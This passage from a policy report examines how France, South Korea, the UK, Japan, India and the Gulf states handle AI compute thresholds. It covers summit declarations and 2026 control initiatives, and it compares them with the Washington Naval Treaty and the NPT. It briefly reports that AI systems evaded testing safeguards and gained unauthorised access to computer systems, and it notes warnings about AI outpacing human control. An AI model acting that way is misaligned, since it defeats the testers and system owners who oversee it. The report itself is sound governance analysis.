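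Mistral was then a few months old. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products rather than models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company, held shares in it, and campaigned against the proposed rules. The German developer Aleph Alpha also lobbied. The joint paper matched what the companies wanted, but that does not show that they persuaded the governments. A government hoping to build a national AI industry could have reached the same view with little prompting.

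The scheme would barely have affected Mistral at first. Mistral 7B, the model the company had released by then, would have passed 10^25 FLOP only after training on more than 200 trillion tokens. But Mistral Large, released less than three months after negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, was already slightly above that threshold by Epoch AI's rough estimate. French ministers had good reason to expect a rule for the largest developers to apply soon to their own.

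The governments did not ask for special treatment for European companies. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the rules would have been open to large and small providers and binding on those that signed up. Reuters, which saw the paper, reported that the European Parliament had wanted to bind only the major providers, most of them American. The three governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less. A rival builder in the payoff model would welcome a limit that held back only the leaders, but a code of conduct would not have made the leaders' models less capable. Its effects would have been mainly commercial, so the governments' position is weak evidence of whether they would support a ceiling on American training runs.

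They partly got their way. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the regulation overall. Under the final Act, developers can use a code of practice to help show that they comply, but the duties are binding. France asked for lighter rules when its own developer stood to be affected, as the payoff model predicts for a rival builder. It later accepted an outcome it had not wanted, as part of a much larger law.

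### South Korea's threshold at 10^26 FLOP

South Korea set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, in the enforcement decree of its AI Basic Act. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026 and it took effect the next day (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed this figure, and the Korean law firm Shin & Kim (2026) gives the same one in its summary of Article 24 of the final decree. The threshold is the total number of operations used in training, although some English accounts express it in operations per second.

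The Korean duties apply only if a model meets the compute threshold, uses cutting-edge technology and is likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* confirms that all the conditions must be met. The provider must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a risk-management system and send the results to the science minister.

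South Korea's enforcement is light. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the authorities will first order a company to correct a breach and fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), compared with the €15 million in the European Act. The government has also promised at least a year without fines or investigations, except in very serious cases.

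Korean officials presented these as the world's first legal safety duties for frontier AI, although the European duties had applied since the previous August. When the law took effect, the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. That was true of the Korean models for which developers had published figures. SK Telecom's A.X K1, for example, was trained with about a fiftieth of the threshold compute. The government's belief is more surprising for American models, because outside estimates had put the training compute of some xAI models well above 10^26 operations by 2025. The government may have relied on the other two conditions, or on the lack of official compute figures.

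### Protection or alignment with the United States

The ministry said it had considered technical progress and foreign rules, naming the American standard of 10^26. Its summary of the draft lists both the European figure of 10^25 and California's 10^26, so it chose the higher one knowingly. The American figure comes from a 2023 presidential order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and California put it into law that September. Sharing a threshold with California makes compliance simpler for companies that operate in both places. It may also help South Korea avoid a dispute with the United States, which supplies its AI chips.

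There is also good evidence that the ministry wanted to protect Korean developers. In the same document, the Ministry of Science and ICT describes its approach as promoting rather than regulating, and mentions the growth of the domestic industry. The ministry also runs the competition for national models, which Shin & Kim's briefing *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) describes as an attempt to end technological, cultural and economic dependence on foreign AI. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, argues that the drafters narrowed the decree to reach as few companies as possible, and treats the 10^26 figure as part of that effort. The two extra conditions, which California's compute-only definition of a frontier model lacks, would give the ministry grounds for exempting a Korean model that passed 10^26.

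The European threshold would not have covered the Korean models of early 2026 either, so South Korea's higher threshold of 10^26 matters only for their successors. The country's largest block of public chips could already support a training run between the two thresholds. The higher threshold probably exempts a generation or so of Korean models from the duties, but the benefit to developers is modest because the duties are light.

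South Korea also passed up a threshold of 10^25, which would have burdened its competitors by covering dozens of American and Chinese models but no Korean ones. A government that wanted to use domestic law against the leaders would have found that threshold attractive, unless it feared American retaliation.

Alignment and protection both led to the same number, so the number cannot show which motive was stronger. How South Korea acts when a national model approaches 10^26 would be better evidence. A government that mainly wanted to match American practice would keep the figure, while a protective one would raise it or use the other two conditions to grant an exemption. The government can change the decree without a new act of parliament. It did so in July 2026, but the summary in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) covers public procurement and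 support for start-ups, and mentions no change to the compute figure.

### States with no compute figure

The broadest survey of such laws is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which covers six of the seven states and leaves out Saudi Arabia. Five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026 for four kinds of provision:

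- duties to assess large-scale risks
- duties to test models or verify claims about them
- prohibitions and the monitoring that supports them
- duties to report serious incidents

The team worked from official texts, recorded a gap only after a full search, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. It had no fluent readers of Korean or Arabic and used AI-assisted translation for those texts, so its details on South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are somewhat less reliable. It also excluded defence and national security.

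Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Most jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI do so by describing it or by naming the content it produces. Only the EU and South Korea also use a measurable trigger such as training compute. Definitions in India and the United Arab Emirates mention large scale without setting a number.

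Rules on testing are weaker still. The researchers found 136, of which six are binding. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but a later section counts Article 30 of the Korean Act as one. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates that article's title as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which suggests state assistance rather than a duty, so the abstract is probably right. South Korea's binding duty is the risk assessment in Article 32. The researchers also found that the Korean Act does not name any catastrophic risk, such as losing control of an AI system, so fear of the most powerful models seems an unlikely reason for the threshold.

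The United Kingdom has built a strong testing body, the AI Security Institute, but has given it no legal powers. The institute examines frontier models for dangerous abilities only when companies choose to submit them, and it cannot order a developer to change anything. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but its government had not enacted any by July 2026. Such rules would have applied mainly to American-owned companies, including Google DeepMind in London.

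Japan addresses all four areas without any binding law on general-purpose AI. A 2025 act to promote AI has no penalties or compute threshold. A 2026 guideline on government purchasing requires suppliers of generative AI to have their systems checked before release and after a major update. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so counting binding provisions may understate the government's influence over Japanese developers.

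India's AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 set out voluntary compliance measures for each stage of an AI system's life. Proposals for independent audits of AI in finance have not become rules.

In the Emirates, the strongest testing rules come from the central bank, which asks licensed financial institutions to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A free zone in Dubai has a separate certification scheme under its data-protection rules. The study found nothing in binding Emirati law that would apply to OpenAI as a developer when it trains models at its Abu Dhabi campus. One would expect this of a host that wants to keep its tenants, though the government may also control the site through unpublished contracts and security conditions.

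There is less evidence on Saudi Arabia. The state data authority, SDAIA, has issued ethics principles and guidance on generative AI, but neither sets a compute threshold.

| State | Compute figure in law | Duties above it | National models against the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10^25 FLOP, from EU law | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Mistral Large 4 probably above it |
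| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP, with two further conditions | Risk assessment and a report to the minister | Early 2026 models at about a fiftieth of it or less |
| United Kingdom, Japan, India, United Arab Emirates | None | None | Not applicable |
| Saudi Arabia | None known | None known | Not applicable |

The blanks in the table are weak evidence of what these states would seek in a treaty. A government without a leading developer has few large training runs to regulate. It might also avoid a threshold to spare its own start-ups, to please foreign investors or because it thinks the whole approach is mistaken.

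### From reporting duties to bans

The study found 127 provisions that prohibit something, and they target uses of AI nearly four times as often as its capabilities. None of the seven states is known to have tried a licensing threshold or a training ceiling domestically.

A treaty could restrict models like SK Telecom's A.X K1, trained with about 2×10^24 FLOP, much more than existing laws do. Korean law requires no frontier safety report for a model trained with that much compute. If SK Telecom sold it in the EU, European law would require documentation and a summary of its training data. Under the Scher draft, the company could not have trained the model.

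If a government considers only the burden on its own developers, and does not want to require a report on a training run, it will be even less willing to ban that run. On that basis, South Korea can be expected to resist any ceiling below 10^26, and France, which has accepted duties at 10^25, might not accept a ban at that level. Either government might still accept a lower ceiling in return for restraints on the United States and China.

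## What governments have said and signed

A government's domestic laws show what it will impose on its own developers, and its diplomacy shows what it is willing to discuss with other governments. The diplomatic record mixes speeches, signed declarations and commitments, which deserve different weights. Speeches deserve the least because a leader can promise almost anything in one. A state that signs a declaration endorses a text that other governments may later quote back to it. A commitment goes further because it names something the government will do, preferably by a certain date. The seven have made many speeches about the dangers of advanced AI and signed several declarations, but few of their commitments concern limits.

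### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The United Kingdom held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. France, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries that endorsed the summit's declaration. They agreed that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse of the most advanced models or from problems in controlling them.

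All seven also signed a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries as signatories, including the United States but not China, plus the European Union. The signatories accepted that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and they agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. This is probably the closest all seven have come to discussing a common threshold, although it would have measured models' capabilities rather than their training compute.

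In Seoul, sixteen companies made a separate set of promises called the Frontier Safety Commitments. The companies included Mistral, Naver, Samsung, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which trained Falcon. Each promised to set the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Developers in France, South Korea and the Emirates have therefore accepted the principle of a limit, but each chooses its own and no outside body enforces it.

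The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, paid much less attention to severe risks. Its statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), focused on the public interest and on narrowing digital divides. It also included the principle that countries must have "ownership of their transition strategies", which suits a sovereign AI programme. The statement set no thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including France, India and China, according to BusinessCloud. Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also signed, but the United Kingdom and the United States refused.

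Downing Street said the communique did too little on security. In The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, officials complained that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. A spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States. The US vice-president, JD Vance, objected on different grounds, warning against "overly precautionary" rules and asking for international regimes that foster AI rather than strangle it, according to TechSpot.

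The United States, the United Kingdom, China and more than 80 other countries and organisations endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which was voluntary and mostly about spreading access to AI. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was easy to endorse because it restricted nobody, so the endorsements are almost no evidence of which treaty thresholds states would prefer.

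### The September 2026 call for control

A more demanding text appeared on 21 September 2026, when leaders were gathering in New York for the UN General Assembly. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Its signatories point to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and they make three requests:

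- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

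Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the same day, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports.

None of the three requests would limit a training run. Testing before release happens only after the developer has trained the model. The signatories want states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, but they don't say what should happen next. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and specifies no technical thresholds. The statement gives no compute figure or list of dangerous abilities.

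A capability threshold would give followers time to catch up but would eventually stop them at the same point as everyone else, whereas a fixed compute threshold would allow more capable models as algorithms improve. Suppose states agreed to stop at an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP to reach today. At first only the leaders could reach it. If the compute required fell threefold each year, a developer could reach it with about 1.2×10^25 FLOP four years later, and Isambard-AI could already complete a run of that size.

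The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The only signatory from the seven is Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates. A president or prime minister signed for most of the other countries. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, which does not make France a signatory.

The United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Saudi Arabia are missing from the launch list. Two days later, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea, Japan, the United States and China had still not signed. The article cautioned against treating a missing signature as opposition to the principle. The statement remains open to new signatories.

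### The United Kingdom

Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, preferred to develop AI safety standards through the G20, a group of large economies, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). The United Kingdom will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and in his speech to the General Assembly in September 2026 he promised to put AI at the heart of it.

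Britain did not sign, but in October it renewed an AI security partnership with Canada, which did. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reproduces the terms. The two governments will collaborate on compatible security standards, share sensitive information about AI risks and arrange regular exchanges on what frontier models can do. The September signatories also wanted common standards and shared reporting from governments. Burnham is therefore unlikely to have stayed out because he disliked those requests, although the partnership contains nothing like the proposed UN institution.

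Burnham used much stronger language on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He was drawing on a letter from the AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

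10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the "Manchester Compact" that Burnham wants the G20 to agree. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

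None of these guardrails limits training, even though Burnham said that nations must draw a line together against the danger. The strongest commitment is that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards could include a compute or capability threshold, but Burnham has not promised one. He admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

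In the payoff model, Burnham's warnings would raise r, the weight on risk. The British government of early 2025 emphasised opportunity and national security, and was hard to call risk-averse. The government of late 2026 might at least consider a ceiling on the leaders. But Burnham also hopes that AI will transform healthcare and create jobs, and he consulted the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before speaking. Neither his speeches nor the guardrails show that he would accept a ceiling low enough to restrict British developers.

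Some British legislators would go further than their government. ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, has asked MPs and peers to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In its statement, the group describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security but welcomes specialised AI for science and medicine. More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed by December 2025, including the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne and the former Conservative environment minister Zac Goldsmith.

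Those signatures are evidence of a risk-averse group inside a state that also funds its own AI industry. The group is small compared with a Parliament of more than 1,400 members, and backbenchers and peers do not negotiate treaties. The campaign statement gives no compute figure, and signing it did not mean endorsing the thresholds in Miotti's own proposal. If the campaign succeeded, ministers would have more reason to seek a ceiling on the leaders, but they could still use the statement's distinction between specialised and superintelligent AI to protect a national model from that ceiling.

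### France

President Emmanuel Macron has often asked for more international control of AI and a stronger French competitor in the same speech. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, he called for better regulation of frontier models. Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* reports that he proposed a platform on which a few democracies would define common standards by September. He also said that France was one of the few countries outside the United States and China able to compete in frontier models, and that it would speed up investment and mobilise more computing power to close the gap within six to twelve months.

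Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that Macron presented the spending on France's own industry partly as insurance against being left behind if international cooperation broke down. The summit took place days after Washington had restricted foreigners' access to two American models. Macron called the restriction a "strictly nationalist" reaction, but he welcomed American officials' recognition of the models' dangers.

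In September, Macron proposed an international organisation at a meeting with Pope Leo XIV in Paris. Таралеж's *Макрон призова за международен контрол върху изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian report, describes its purpose as preventing a small number of companies or states from controlling the most powerful models. That concern corresponds to b in the payoff model, the follower's loss from being behind. A government with this aim could support a ceiling on the leaders, but it would oppose a licensing system run by Washington and Beijing because that would concentrate control further.

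France also initiated a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, two days after the Finnish and Norwegian launch. ChannelNews quotes the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, calling for stronger guardrails "without delay" and for global governance of AI. The article suggests that France had not signed the September call because it wanted to initiate its own text.

On 9 November, Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes its main commitments. Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will also put non-sensitive results in a public repository and improve the reporting of serious incidents. Developers promise to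 let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to have ways of shutting them down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

Mistral, France's leading AI developer, signed Macron's Paris Call alongside its American competitors OpenAI and Anthropic, accepting outside evaluation and a shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts ten signatory companies but notes that they agreed on no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

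Only six countries had signed by the day after the meeting: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The other five had all signed the September call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists that call among the efforts it builds on, so France was comfortable citing it in its own declaration. Bahrain's signature suggests that Macron had given up the idea of working only with democracies.

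The Paris declaration has much in common with the September call but apparently omits the capability thresholds and the proposed UN institution. The omission suits the French government, which hopes to have a frontier developer by mid-2027. It may also have helped Macron win companies' support or keep the United States in the discussion. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

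### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan has preferred voluntary rules that leave each government free to supervise developers in its own way. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it started the Hiroshima Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi referred to the process at the UN in September 2026. She joined Macron's meeting in November but did not sign the declaration. Libnanews reports that she offered the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute, asked for closer cooperation on assessing risks and stressed that states might monitor models in different ways.

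A ceiling has to be the same everywhere to work, so it leaves little room for different approaches. Takaichi's remarks therefore suggest some resistance to a treaty threshold of any size, which fits Japan's reliance on guidance at home. But she was talking about monitoring models already being built, and might answer differently if the alternative were an unlimited race between the United States and China.

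President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea spoke at the UN about sharing the benefits of AI. The speech is what one would expect from an importer, but it is weaker evidence than the publicly funded competition to train Korean models from scratch, because almost any government can support shared benefits. South Korea hosted the summit at which all seven discussed severe risks, yet it signed neither the September call nor the Paris declaration.

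India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Of the seven governments' statements at the UN, this is the most direct objection to a treaty that would close off development to countries still catching up. His statement does not imply a particular compute threshold. Even a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed Sarvam's largest published model, though the Scher draft would also have required American and Chinese approval. An Indian government that believed in this right could object more to needing that approval than to the ceiling.

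India has signed texts that put fewer demands on developers or gave more prominence to access. It endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summit declarations and hosted the New Delhi summit. It did not join the September signatories, although they also wanted to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. India may have stayed out because a UN institution with power to verify models could become a barrier for Indian developers, but the government does not seem to have said so.

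### The Gulf states

The Emirates are an awkward case for the payoff model, which predicted that an importer or host would avoid endorsing limits on its suppliers. By signing the declaration, Sheikh Abdullah requested mandatory testing of models from companies such as OpenAI. But a host could support the declaration without losing a tenant, because testing before release would not stop OpenAI from filling its Abu Dhabi campus with chips, and the text contains no caps on processing speed. The passage on equal access to AI's benefits also suits a country that obtains much of its AI from abroad.

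The signature does show that the Emirates were willing to discuss international verification while the United States was not. This is significant because the Emirates need American permission to import advanced chips. Their willingness had limits, since they did not join the Paris declaration in November, although Bahrain signed both texts. A UN institution would give the Emirates a formal voice that they would not have in the G20, Burnham's preferred forum, because they are not members.

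Saudi Arabia's record is shorter. It endorsed the Bletchley declaration and signed the Seoul statement but was not among the first signatories of the September or November texts. Both Gulf states made AI partnerships with Washington in 2025, and Saudi Arabia might worry about endangering its access to chips, though the same worry did not stop the Emirates from signing. Without a clear statement from Riyadh about limits on training, its absence could mean anything from disagreement to lack of interest.

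The table shows how the seven responded to the main texts on severe risks. The 2026 entries cover the first signatories of each text, and both texts remain open to new signatories.

| State | Seoul statement, May 2024 | September 2026 call | Paris declaration, November 2026 | Approach its leaders emphasised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Signed | Not signed | Attended, not signed | Common standards through the G20 |
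| France | Signed | Not signed | Signed as host | Its own declaration and an international body |
| Japan | Signed | Not signed | Attended, not signed | Hiroshima Process and technical cooperation |
| South Korea | Signed | Not signed | Not signed | Shared benefits |
| India | Signed | Not signed | Not signed | Each nation's right to develop models |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed | Signed | Not signed | Exploring a UN institution |
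| Saudi Arabia | Signed | Not signed | Not signed | None known |

### Why six of the seven did not sign in September

The governments that did not sign may have been protecting their national projects. Most of the signatories have no large programme to train models, and six of the seven countries with ambitions on that scale did not sign. But Canada and Germany signed even though they have their own developers, and in November France accepted testing and reporting commitments that covered Mistral. If the absent governments were protecting national projects, they probably objected to the institution and its capability thresholds, because France's later text contained most of the other provisions.

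Another possible reason is deference to the United States, which has opposed global control of AI at successive meetings. This is unlikely to be Macron's reason, since he criticised Washington publicly and issued his own declaration without an American signature. It is also a poor general explanation, because close American allies such as Canada, Australia and Germany signed, as did the Emirates. Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia could still have stayed out to avoid a dispute with their main supplier of AI chips, but their governments have said too little to establish this.

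Direct evidence is strongest for a preference for another forum. Burnham chose the G20 and followed up with a list of principles. France organised its own meeting, and Takaichi has the Hiroshima Process. States had many forums to choose from. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in which the G7 met AI executives and all 193 UN members held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea also belong, with the United States, to an international network for testing advanced AI. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government announced that it would coordinate the network.

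Governments can protect national projects through their choice of forum, because whoever hosts the talks has more influence over whether a draft contains a threshold and how high it is. The G20 includes the United States, China and all of the seven except the Emirates, but it works by consensus, so either country could block any limit it disliked. A small group of democracies could agree more easily, but it would exclude China, so its limit would not restrain one of the two leaders. Britain and France might each sincerely prefer their own forum and also hope to keep out a threshold that would hurt their developers.

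American opposition makes all these positions easier to hold. A government can call for verification and thresholds without expecting to have to obey them soon, and it can refuse to sign without being blamed for blocking a treaty. This may be why none of the seven appears to have proposed a numerical treaty threshold. France and South Korea have compute thresholds that apply at home, but neither government has been reported as proposing its figure as a worldwide limit. To propose one, a government would have to decide how much of its own programme it would give up, and no negotiation has yet forced any of the seven to make that decision.

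## Earlier treaties in which second-rank states bargained over limits

Several of the seven states have faced a similar decision in other negotiations. Japan and France bargained over battleships in 1921 and 1922. In the 1960s Japan and other industrial states negotiated what they would get for renouncing nuclear weapons, and India refused the terms. In 2016 India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bargained over refrigerant gases that their people were only beginning to use in large amounts. The payoff model predicted that such states would seek limits close to the levels they expected to reach, rather than their levels when they signed. Some did, but others accepted a low limit in exchange for something they valued more.

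### Battleships: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building very large battleships. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to stop building and to scrap ships if the others did the same. The resulting treaty limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and of aircraft carriers. Its text is printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

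| State | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

The treaty also barred all five states from having any capital ship above 35,000 tons, much as a ceiling on AI training would apply equally to every country. The unequal tonnage totals, which caused most of the argument, were closer to a limit on each country's stock of AI chips.

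Japan wanted a fleet 70 percent the size of the American one. Sadao Asada explains in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) that Japanese planners believed a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's at a 70 percent ratio, but 67 percent stronger at 60 percent. Japan therefore based its figure on a theory of how to avoid defeat, and only loosely on the fleet it had or expected to build.

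The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 percent. He had admitted in 1919 that Japan could not keep up with American shipbuilding, and he thought American bases in the western Pacific mattered more than a few percentage points of tonnage. In exchange for the lower ratio, Japan obtained Article XIX, which barred the United States from building new bases or strengthening existing ones in the Philippines and Guam. The freeze did not cover Hawaii, and Japan had to accept a similar one on several of its own islands. Without better bases nearby, the American fleet would have found it hard to use its larger numbers against Japan.

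Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, its newest battleship, which Hughes had wanted to scrap as unfinished. The United States and Britain demanded equivalent exceptions. The Spectator (1921) reported that the United States kept two ships of the Maryland class and Britain gained the right to build two new battleships. Exempting one Japanese ship therefore gave Japan's rivals four modern ones, although they had to scrap six older ships in return.

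Many Japanese officers never accepted the bargain. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, argued that the United States could quickly turn its industrial wealth into warships, so a poorer country needed a larger fleet in peacetime. A follower could make the same complaint about a training ceiling. If the treaty collapsed, the state with the most chips could resume large runs first, even if every state had obeyed the same limit until then. Asada describes how Kato Kanji's faction gained control of naval planning after the minister died in 1923. The navy kept seeking 70 percent for smaller warships and planned to use large submarines to wear down an approaching American fleet. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

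### Why France gave up battleships and kept submarines

France's opening plan was much like the one the payoff model assigns to a rival builder. According to Joel Blatt's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, its navy wanted one maximum tonnage for every country, low enough for a state of moderate means to reach with some sacrifice. It objected to basing the limits on existing fleets, because France had built few large ships during the war and would be locked into an inferior position. If Britain and the United States insisted on a higher limit, France wanted at least two-thirds of their figure.

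Hughes used existing fleets as the baseline. When the French delegation claimed the right to build ten battleships of 35,000 tons each, he wrote to the prime minister, Aristide Briand. The Evening Post's *A Frank Statement* (1921) summarises the letter. The three largest navies were giving up about 40 percent of their strength, and an equal cut would have left France with 102,000 tons, but Hughes was offering 175,000. He warned that without a treaty, Britain and the United States would soon have more than six times France's tonnage. He also refused to discuss ships that a nation needed or hoped for but had no prospect of building.

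Briand accepted the battleship limit within days, and France gave up little by doing so. Blatt found that the French Navy had concluded more than a year earlier that it had no urgent need for new battleships, because it already had a 25 percent lead over Italy, its main rival in the Mediterranean. At the national defence council on 26 December 1921, the navy minister said he would not spend one centime on the capital ships that the treaty allowed. Briand regretted learning this so late, since he could have traded the battleships for concessions elsewhere. The French claim to 350,000 tons was therefore a poor guide to what France meant to build, and a follower's opening demand in AI talks could be just as misleading.

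France wanted submarines and light surface ships, which were cheaper than battleships, to protect the sea route to North Africa, from which it planned to bring colonial troops in a European war. Briand told Hughes that battleships were for attack, whereas light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines were for defence, and that France could not accept similar cuts to the defensive vessels. His government demanded 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other light vessels. The British had hoped to abolish submarines. When France refused to compromise, they refused to limit the cruisers they would need against submarines, so the treaty did not limit the total tonnage of either type. By Blatt's annual figures, French naval programmes between 1924 and 1934 came to about 350,000 tons, with light ships as the priority.

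France also agreed to the same battleship limit as Italy, having calculated that Italy could not afford to catch up in the ships that mattered. Equal limits can suit a follower that is richer than its nearest rival. The payoff model has only one follower, so it omits such rivalries.

In 1927 the United States invited the same powers to negotiate limits on smaller warships, and France declined to take part on those terms. In its reply, published by the U.S. Department of State, France argued that a few powers could settle battleship limits among themselves because practically nobody else had battleships, but that every navy had an interest in light vessels. Similarly, the United States and China could agree on a training compute ceiling of 10^27 FLOP without much affecting anyone else, whereas a ceiling of 10^24 would bind dozens of countries that might expect to be consulted.

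### Nuclear technology: the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, although France and China did not join until 1992. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that they comply.

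The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set the follower states' limit at zero weapons, so industrial states without the bomb bargained over its other terms. Japan, West Germany and Italy had or were planning large nuclear power programmes. They feared that inspectors would learn their companies' secrets and that the nuclear powers would use the treaty to dominate a growing export business. Italy had a seat on the Geneva committee negotiating the text, but Japan and West Germany did not, so they pressed their case through other governments, above all the United States.

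The first American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from 1965, had no article on civilian nuclear energy. The joint text of August 1967 had one, and Mexico then led an effort to add a duty to cooperate. The final Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. Members also commit to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help are to contribute to civilian programmes elsewhere, especially in the developing world. Article III requires inspections to avoid hampering economic or technological development. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to put their own civilian facilities under IAEA inspection so that they would not gain a commercial advantage.

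Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1970 but ratified it only in June 1976, after obtaining assurances that the IAEA would treat it as favourably as Euratom, the European nuclear organisation that runs its own inspections. Japan then built plants to enrich uranium and to separate plutonium from used fuel. It now owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Article IV allowed Japan to master nearly all of the technology while forgoing nuclear weapons.

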